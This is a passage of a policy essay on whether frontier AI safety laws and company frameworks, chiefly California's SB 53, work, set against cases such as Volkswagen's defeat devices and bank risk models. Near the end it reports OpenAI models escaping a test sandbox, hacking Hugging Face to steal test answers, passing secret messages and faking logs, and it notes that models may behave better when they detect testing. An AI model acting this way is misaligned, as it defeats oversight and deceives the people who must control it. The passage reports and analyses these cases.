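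Gallagher describes two similar cases. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult puzzle test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests applied, though it later said it had run some additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that users of the mode had already been using a new model. This resembles Larkfield's trick of calling a new model an update.

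Clearer wording doesn't always help. Elon Musk's company xAI had committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, saying the limit didn't apply to coding models.

OpenAI's framework did constrain the company six months after the dispute. In early August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. It paused some of the work and slowed the model down, as reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). The case shows that companies do not always abandon safety commitments when they become burdensome.

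The pause was short enough that Astra was on the market by November. It also followed a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so alarm may have prompted the pause as much as the framework did. OpenAI then began rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs. If the safeguards in dispute in February would have cost a similar amount, OpenAI saved a lot by reading its framework narrowly.

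### What would be different under a law

Anthropic's managers propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company's board approves them. Karnofsky says version 3.0 took a year of effort, but nobody outside the company could have blocked it. A legislature can also weaken a rule, as New York's did, but then the developer has to persuade people outside the company.

A law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals. How much this would help depends on why the promise failed, and Anthropic's explanations differ in emphasis. In the policy itself, the company blames a "collective action problem", in which careful developers fall behind and careless ones set the pace. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. If competition was the main cause, a law would remove most of the competitive pressure, except from foreign developers. If the policy's design was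 at fault, a law with the same design would fail in much the same way.

The pressure on Anthropic's staff would probably remain if the safeguards became law. Even if its rivals faced the same rule, a binding pause could cost a developer billions. A developer that judged its own models would therefore still have a reason to find them just below the threshold, so someone else would have to judge them. Security against the strongest states would also be no easier to achieve if a law required it. In practice, such a law would ban the most capable models until governments helped protect them, which some of its supporters might want.

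California's SB 53 makes parts of these frameworks enforceable, so OpenAI's dispute was a possible first test of the law. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

Anthropic also responded to SB 53, publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where it could drop its commitment to pause without violating the compliance framework.

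OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, two weeks after it slowed Astra down, it said the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. One would also expect this from a company that had just taken on the burden of safeguards its rivals could still skip.

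## What became of costly and cheap safety rules in other settings?

Frontier AI rules are only about three years old and bind a handful of companies. Safety rules in other fields have had longer to succeed or fail. New York City's law on hiring software and Ontario's surgical checklists took little effort to comply with. Bank capital rules, diesel emission limits and an American seat-belt device placed heavy burdens on companies or drivers. None of the five did what its supporters had hoped. Removing lead from petrol was also expensive, but it largely worked. Aircraft certification has mostly worked too.

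### Employers that decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for race and sex bias. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software advances people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose ratio is far below 0.8 can still comply by publishing it.

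For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

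Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same product slightly differently. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A missing audit may mean that a company has no such software, has decided its software doesn't count, or is breaking the law. A New York employer only has to defend a claim about how much weight its recruiters gave to a score, whereas Larkfield's lawyers, who called a new AI model an update, at least had to defend a claim about the model.

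The audit rule was expensive for the employers it was most meant to expose, though it looks cheap on average. The audit is a minor expense for an employer with good results. Bad results can cost far more, because publishing them gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The fine for a single continuing violation can't exceed $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

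The city did little to change that calculation. Its consumer protection agency relied on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the state comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, three quarters never reached the agency. City staff had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so the law may yet have more effect.

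*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring software, although the city hadn't taken action against anyone. It isn't clear that applicants benefited, since human recruiters can discriminate too and no law requires employers to audit them for it.

### A checklist that takes minutes

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The checklist appeared to offer a large benefit for a few minutes of staff time, and thousands of hospitals soon adopted it.

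From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the checklist's introduction at 101 hospitals, covering almost 216,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which allows for a modest benefit but not for the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

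On paper, compliance was almost perfect. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations in every period after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial accompanying the study, as reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. There is some reason to share his doubt. When one Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. (Staff probably also had more time to finish the form when a case was less urgent, so the checklist can't take all the credit.)

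The checklist may also be less effective than the 2009 results suggested. That study had no control group, and its hospitals knew that researchers were watching them. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, partly because a fifth of the operations were on eyes. In a reply published by Longwoods, critics, some of whom had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, disputed the Ontario study's methods and feared that the study would harm patients. A later randomised study in two Norwegian hospitals gives them some support, as Haugen and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

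If nominal compliance explains what happened in Ontario, the hospitals had very little to gain from it. Ticking the boxes without having the conversation saves a few minutes, whereas faking Larkfield's sixty-day test saves nearly $200 million. A rule can evidently lose its effect even when nobody has a strong motive to evade it. Surgeons and nurses had to change how they talked to each other, but the province counted forms. Most of the studies that found effects as large as the first study's combined the checklist with extensive team training. Ontario didn't require such training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. A duty to hold a safety meeting before every AI release could lose its effect in the same way.

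### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is its funding from shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to, so regulators set a minimum. Banks usually want to hold less because they find this funding expensive. Before 2007, regulators sorted loans into broad categories with a flat requirement for each. Under the international standard Basel II, large banks could instead use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and riskier loans required more capital. National supervisors had to approve every model.

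Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the gradual approval of German banks' risk models to test how honestly banks estimated default risk. Supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans and not for others. The same firm might also have borrowed from two banks, one whose estimate affected its capital requirement and one whose estimate didn't. Both banks were predicting whether the firm would default within a year.

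For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital than when they did not. At a typical level of risk, that reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. The gap between the estimates and actual defaults was even larger. For every €100 of unsecured lending in the group that banks rated safest, their estimates implied €1.90 of capital, while the actual default rate implied €6.10. If capital had been based on actual default rates, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion for all the unsecured lending under the new approach, or 76% more than the rules required.

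The pattern is consistent with a motive to understate risk. Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks did, and the bias was larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Banks also charged at least as much interest on these loans as on comparable ones, which suggests that their loan officers knew the risk was higher than the models showed.

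But banks don't seem to have simply rewritten their existing estimates. Those didn't drop when a bank switched to the new approach, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed. Most of the bias came from new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Staff may have left their unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of the data they fed into an approved model. Or, more innocently, firms may borrow from whichever bank is most optimistic about them, so the most mistaken estimates end up in the records. Behn and colleagues think deliberate optimisation is the most natural explanation, but the bank is short of capital in both cases.

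Official approval of each model didn't prevent this. Supervisors were supposed to oversee every model, and many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters. Regulators face a similar problem under the American state AI laws, with fewer staff, since each developer writes its own account of its risks. They also lack an advantage that banking supervisors had. Borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare predictions with results within a few years.

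The capital rules lost only some of their effect, since banks still had to hold capital, and regulators have since tried to repair the system. In 2017 they agreed on an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own calculation can fall below the result of a standard formula. *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that American regulators, who had pushed hard for the floor, have now dropped it. However, their new proposal would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, though not for trading losses, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve expects to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

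In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of everything the bank owns, however risky. A leverage ratio is harder to manipulate, but it gives a bank no credit for making safer loans. A fixed sixty-day test for every frontier model would also be harder to manipulate, but it would give a developer no credit for building a safer model.

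### Engines that recognised the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The American limit for cars sold in the late 2000s was 0.07 grams a mile, much stricter than Europe's. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but according to the plea agreement it signed in 2017, supervisors realised they couldn't design an engine that would meet the limit and still attract enough customers. So engineers wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the EPA announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

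Engineers at West Virginia University had used portable equipment and a grant of less than $100,000 to expose the problem. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one of the two Volkswagens they drove emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. A BMW mostly met it, so the limit was achievable, at least in a more expensive car. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed only after regulators threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell its next models.

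The threat of fines hadn't deterred Volkswagen. The law allowed up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice, and the company eventually paid more than that in penalties, buybacks and compensation. In terms of the enforcement models, the penalty was enormous, but the chance of detection must have looked close to zero to Volkswagen. The company should have expected a higher chance, since the EPA had caught seven makers of heavy diesel engines doing something similar in 1998.

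European law let carmakers reduce the emission controls on diesel cars when necessary to protect the engine, and several carmakers turned the controls down in ordinary cool weather. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation tested 15 modern diesel cars and found that they emitted about seven times the European limit on the road. From 2017 Europe added road tests with portable equipment, at first allowing new models to emit about twice the laboratory limit. Later diesel cars were much cleaner. The laboratory limit hadn't changed, but to pass, cars now also had to control their emissions on the road.

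Frontier AI developers could run into this problem even with honest engineers. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would for customers, without anyone at Larkfield having programmed it to.

### A safety device that annoyed voters

The American seat-belt interlock failed even though it worked roughly as intended. Under a federal standard, most new cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Carmakers could have installed automatic protection such as airbags instead, but the interlock was much cheaper. Drivers bore most of the burden. Even a dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting.

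Some drivers left the belt buckled and sat on it, or had the system disconnected. Even so, roadside surveys found belt use of around half or somewhat more in the new cars, compared with less than a third in the previous year's models. The device was probably saving lives when Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale. In the same backlash, Congress also stopped regulators from requiring a milder measure, a warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

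By the early 1980s, only about one American driver in nine wore a seat belt. States then began requiring belts, starting with New York in 1984, and use eventually rose to about 90%. Like the interlock, these laws require drivers to buckle up, but a driver who forgets can still get to work and usually isn't fined.

Most of the duties in frontier AI laws fall on a few companies, so ordinary users rarely notice them. Longer testing before a release, for example, doesn't take away a model people already use. A rule that switched off a popular model overnight might be received the way the interlock was.

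### Costly rules that largely held

For decades, refiners added lead to petrol because it was the cheapest way to stop engines from knocking. Lead harms children's brains even at low doses. The EPA began to restrict it in the 1970s, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, fought the agency in court and lost. In 1985 the EPA lowered the limit by more than 90%, to 0.1 grams a gallon, starting in January 1986. It estimated that this would cost refiners about $600 million in the first year.

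Pirkle and colleagues reported in 1994 that the average lead level in Americans' blood had fallen by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, as lead almost disappeared from petrol. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans over the same period, but the change in petrol was probably the largest cause.

Compliance was easier to secure than in the other cases for several reasons. An inspector can buy fuel at any filling station and have a laboratory measure the lead in it. The country had only a few hundred refineries to watch, and refiners already knew how to make unleaded petrol. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the catalytic converters they had begun to fit under a separate rule, so a powerful industry wanted the restrictions to work.

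The policy still had serious gaps. Leaded petrol was cheaper at the pump, and in the early 1980s more than one in ten drivers of cars built for unleaded fuel used leaded anyway, sometimes after widening the filler pipe. Small refiners had looser limits for years. The EPA considered relaxing the rules in 1982 but tightened them instead. Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. A complete ban for road vehicles came only in 1996, more than twenty years after the first limits, and an AI rule that took that long to work could easily come too late.

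Aircraft certification is a better comparison for AI in one respect, because nobody can measure the safety of a new aircraft as directly as the amount of lead in petrol. Manufacturers spend years on tests and analysis before they can sell a new type. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Judging by crashes, the system has worked very well. American airlines' passenger jets went more than eighteen years, from August 2006 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person.

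Boeing's 737 MAX shows how the system can fail. As with Larkfield's "update", the company saved money by presenting something new as something already approved. It certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s, which reduced the testing and pilot training required. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots had to train in a simulator, according to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, and two of its employees misled the FAA about how it worked. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

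The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and Boeing lost more than $20 billion. Aviation regulators can usually learn from a crash because investigators outside the company publish the cause, but an irreversible AI catastrophe would give regulators no chance to do the same.

### What separates the rules that held?

| Rule | Main cost | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software audits | Low, unless the results are bad | Employers decided whether the law applied | Few published audits |
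| Surgical checklists in Ontario | A few minutes of staff time | Hospitals | High reported use, no clear fall in deaths |
| Bank capital based on banks' own models | High, for banks | Banks, with supervisors' approval | Much less capital than intended |
| Diesel limits | High, for carmakers | Laboratory tests on a known schedule | Emissions far over the limit on the road |
| Seat-belt interlock | Annoyance, for drivers | The device itself | More belt use, then repeal |
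| Lead in petrol | High, for refiners | Refiners' reports and fuel samples | Lead almost gone |
| Aircraft certification | High, for manufacturers | The FAA and manufacturers' employees | Few crashes, one grave failure |

Cost is a poor predictor of which of these rules worked, since both cheap ones disappointed and two expensive ones succeeded. But cost does seem to affect how a rule fails. Ontario's hospitals probably neglected the checklist, which better training might have fixed. Volkswagen's engineers found an ingenious way to evade the diesel limits, and a company with that much at stake will look for another when regulators block the first. For an expensive AI requirement, deliberate evasion is the failure to plan for.

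Large penalties don't explain the pattern either, since Volkswagen faced one of the largest and cheated anyway. But a penalty can be too small for a rule to work, as in New York, where no employer with a damaging audit had a financial reason to publish it.

Self-assessment looks more promising as an explanation, though it isn't enough on its own. Employers, hospitals and banks all reported on themselves, but refiners also reported their own lead use, and Boeing's employees did much of Boeing's certification. Refiners, however, couldn't stop someone else from repeating the measurement. Self-assessment becomes much riskier when nobody can easily check it, or when the company chooses and pays the checker. Researchers changed that last arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

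Measurability comes closest to explaining which rules worked, but the diesel case shows that the conditions of measurement matter too. Nitrogen oxides are as easy to measure as lead, but for years regulators measured them only in a test that carmakers could anticipate. A car can be built to emit less during a test, while the lead content of petrol is the same whether or not anyone is checking. The rules that fared better relied on outside measurements, of lead in fuel or of crashes, made in conditions that the implementer didn't control. The diesel limits began to work much better once regulators measured emissions in such conditions.

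The interlock is an exception, because Congress abolished it even though it was about as verifiable as a rule can be. Verification helps stop implementers from evading a rule, but it does little to stop voters who hate the rule from getting it repealed. It could even hasten repeal, since people who can't evade a rule have more reason to campaign against it.

Most of today's frontier AI duties do poorly by this standard, because developers largely control both the tests and what counts as passing. Some parts are easier to check. A regulator could try, without warning, to jailbreak the version of a model that customers use, much as an inspector buys petrol to test it. This kind of check isn't possible for the security around a model's weights or the behaviour of a model that only the developer's staff use.

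### How hand-picked cases can mislead

Seven cases can't establish any of this firmly. Volkswagen's cheating is famous because engineers caught it, whereas a carmaker that cheated more cleverly would look like evidence that the rule had worked. Researchers also study scandals more than rules that quietly succeed, so a set of well-documented cases probably contains too many failures. The counter-examples have the opposite bias, since people remember leaded petrol for being an unusually clear victory.

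With so few cases, it is also easy to adjust an explanation until it fits. Measurability alone doesn't explain the diesel case, so one adds that the implementer mustn't control the measurement conditions. The interlock still doesn't fit, so one adds public support. Each addition is plausible, but with both, the explanation could fit almost any seven cases. A fairer test would draw rules at random from a national register and ask people who didn't know the outcomes to rate each rule for cost and measurability, then predict which had held.

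The outcomes aren't strictly comparable either. Researchers judged Local Law 144 by how many audits they could find, and the checklist by how many patients died. The checklist would have looked successful in Ontario's hospitals if Urbach and colleagues had counted completed forms. Most of these cases also lack a comparison with having no rule. German banks held too little capital under Basel II, but they might have held less with no requirement.

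Whether a safety rule seems to have worked can also depend on when people judge it. In 1975 a critic could have dismissed the restrictions on lead as slow and full of exemptions. In September 2018, a month before the first 737 MAX crash, almost anyone would have called aircraft certification a complete success.

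## Is a requirement followed in name only worse than none?

With the invented numbers used earlier, compliance in name only made the costly rule worth −10 and the cheap one −11, so both were worse than no rule. Those figures depend on two guesses, the harm of false assurance and the benefit that survives. The costly rule would do no net harm if its surviving benefit were 20 instead of 10, and the cheap rule would do none if its surviving benefit were 16 instead of 5.

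### How a hollow rule does harm

False assurance does harm when it leads somebody to drop a useful precaution. Suppose a hospital chain normally tests an AI model for a month before its doctors use it. The chain reads that an outside team examined Larkfield's model for sixty days, so it skips its own tests. But Larkfield gave that team only questions the model already refused, so nobody has tested the model properly.

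This harm is limited because people can relax only if they know about the rule and believe it works. Most members of the public have no precautions to drop, though legislators and large customers do. Governor Newsom used the complacency argument against SB 1047 in 2024, but it applies to almost any partial safety rule, including good ones. It justifies having no rule only if the complacency does more harm than the rule prevents.

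Paperwork can also take time from people who would otherwise make models safer. If Larkfield has 50 safety researchers and ten of them spend the year on reports that nobody uses, it loses a fifth of its safety research. The earlier model included their salaries in the cost of nominal compliance, but not the dangers they would have found.

A rule followed in name only may keep a better one from being passed, because legislators can say that they have already dealt with the problem. Some laws also block other rules directly. The California Legislature barred cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which probably matters little, since few cities would try. A draft federal bill could matter much more. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would override, for three years, state laws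 that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it and developers then followed the federal rules in name only, states couldn't use such laws to make up for it.

When everyone knows that a rule is followed in name only, it gives no false assurance, but it can discredit later rules. Voters may conclude that AI regulation is just paperwork, and developers may expect the next rule to be as easy to get around.

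### What a hollow rule leaves behind

Even an insincere safety framework is a written promise that outsiders can compare with what the company does. In February 2026, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published one. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan notes, so a company that pretends to follow its framework takes a legal risk that it wouldn't take by staying silent.

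Developers also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, every quarter or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* by Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. After a disaster, a prosecutor could compare what Larkfield told the state with what its engineers knew. Outsiders can't do this in the meantime because amendments took the assessments of internal-use risk out of the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

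Incident reports can be useful even if a company's safety tests are worthless, because they tell the government what went wrong in practice. This was much of the argument for a light law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which legislators who act early may lock in bad policies, and those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. A Brookings explainer gives a similar rationale. On this view, even a weak law is worthwhile if legislators learn from it and then strengthen it.

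### When a weak floor lowers safety

A weak rule can reduce safety even if every company obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on the same product in turn. The maker trains a general-purpose AI model and brings it to some level of safety. The adapter then fits it to a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

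Suppose revenue is 2 for each unit of final safety, with a fixed equal split, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the maker adds m and the adapter adds a, final safety is m + a and their profits are:

Maker's profit = (m + a) − m²

Adapter's profit = (m + a) − a²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.5 of safety, the point at which a little more would cost as much as it earns. Final safety is 1.0 and each company makes 0.75.

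Now a regulator requires the adapter's finished product to reach at least 0.9. This lowers final safety from 1.0 to 0.9, because the maker moves first and knows that the adapter must reach 0.9 whatever it receives. If the maker adds nothing, the adapter has to supply all 0.9 at a cost of 0.81. Its share of the revenue is 0.9, so it still makes 0.09 and stays in business. The maker collects 0.9 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.75 it made before.

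| Floor on maker | Floor on adapter | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

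With these numbers, only floors between 0.75 and 1 backfire. Below that range, the maker earns more by investing as before. A floor of 1.2 raises safety, although the adapter only breaks even and the maker has to add a little to keep the adapter from quitting. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the adapter backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the maker's share is larger.

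Their second result is more encouraging. With floors of 1 on the maker and 2 on the adapter, final safety doubles and both companies make more money than they would without a rule. They couldn't reliably reach this outcome by agreement, because once the maker has brought the product to 1, the adapter earns the most by adding only 0.5, which raises its own profit to 1.25 and leaves the maker with 0.5. The maker expects this and invests less from the start. Under a binding rule, each company can count on the other to meet its floor.

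Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that companies either comply or leave the market, so their results are about weak rules, not evasion. But their example can be extended to show what evasion could add. Suppose the maker trusts the 0.9 floor and invests nothing, while the adapter fakes its compliance and adds only the 0.5 that suits it. Final safety is then 0.5, half of what it was without a rule, and the maker's profit drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The extra damage comes entirely from the maker's false assurance about the adapter, because if the maker had known about the evasion, it would have invested 0.5 as before and safety would have stayed at 1.0.

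SB 53 applies to makers, so it isn't the kind of rule that backfires in this model. New York City's hiring law is closer, because it makes employers, rather than the software's makers, responsible for the audit. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. It is plausible that they would pay for a medical tool that gives fewer wrong answers, but much less plausible that they would pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, since most of that risk falls on other people.

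### What SB 53 missed in 2026

SB 53's reporting duty didn't cover the July hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack in a closed environment, with the usual safety filters off. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

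In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. On 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

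Each part of that definition leaves room for argument. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The increase in catastrophic risk is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a company can hardly judge it before investigating, and the report is supposed to start the investigation.

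Legislators created this gap during negotiations over the bill. A California State Senate press release from July 2025 listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that developers would have to report. Legislators later limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The earlier version would very likely have covered the Hugging Face hack. Reporting it would have taken OpenAI almost no money or effort, so legislators weakened a requirement that was easy to meet.

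SB 53 also missed other incidents, in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into outside organisations' systems and OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The public learned about the Hugging Face hack because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had seen irregular behaviour in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

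Another drawback of voluntary disclosure, Arnold and Llerena point out, is that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. A narrow reporting law leaves companies with that incentive to keep quiet. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

State attorneys general have looked mostly outside the AI safety laws for grounds to take legal action over the hack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites consumer protection and data privacy statutes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. He also has a binding agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring that includes security commitments, according to a Politico story relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI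 over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). SB 53 may still be useful against a company that breaks its own framework, but in its first big incident, older, more general laws gave prosecutors more grounds for legal action.

### Protection that employees may not have

Whistleblowers could make up for some of these gaps, but Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53's promise to protect them is misleading. The law's special protections cover only employees in certain safety roles. According to the San Francisco Public Press account, the problem they report must already have injured or killed someone or point to a catastrophic risk. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and find weaknesses.

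These limits could give employees false assurance. An engineer who has read that California protects AI whistleblowers might speak up about a dangerous test and then discover that the law doesn't cover their job. Without SB 53, the engineer might have called a lawyer first. Tech Policy Press warns that the law's narrow scope could discourage employees with reasonable concerns, but credits it with requiring companies to tell staff about their rights and provide a secure internal channel for reports.

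The criticism is a little too harsh, because even the thin duty in SB 53 extends the reach of an older, stronger law. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, California already protects employees in every industry who tell the government about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. That older law doesn't protect contractors, or people who report a danger that breaks no law. But SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so an employee in any role who reports such a breach to the attorney general should now have the older law's protection. They wouldn't have had it when the framework was just a company policy.

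### A base or a delay?

A weak law's effect on the chance of getting a stronger one can matter more than its direct effects. In the earlier model, the cheap rule was worth −11 when followed in name only, and the costly rule was worth 35 once adopted. The loss from the cheap rule is canceled if having it raises the chance of later getting the costly one by about 31 percentage points, and doubled if it lowers that chance by the same amount.

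Critics of SB 53 mostly argue by comparing it with the vetoed SB 1047. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. They may well be right, but the veto caused that two-year delay. By 2025 SB 1047 was no longer an option, and the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no California law, or a different compromise with the same governor. Wiener still calls SB 53 strong, and told KQED that he had wanted a meaningful bill that Newsom "would sign".

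There are some signs of delay. A weak law can give politicians cover. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's office replied that the question ignored SB 53, and added that SB 53 was designed to be updated. A flawed law also does more damage when other states copy it. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident, so its gaps now exist in three states.

The evidence that SB 53 served as a base for later legislation is stronger. It gave legislators a text to amend and an agency to question, which they did at the August hearing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The law also requires the state to revisit it every year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom signed bills that set up a state-recognised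 system for auditing AI (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*). On 7 December, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) says brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

There is also little sign that the public relaxed. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek thinks trust in AI may be at an all-time low. People who distrust AI companies that much are unlikely to be relying on SB 53 to keep them safe.

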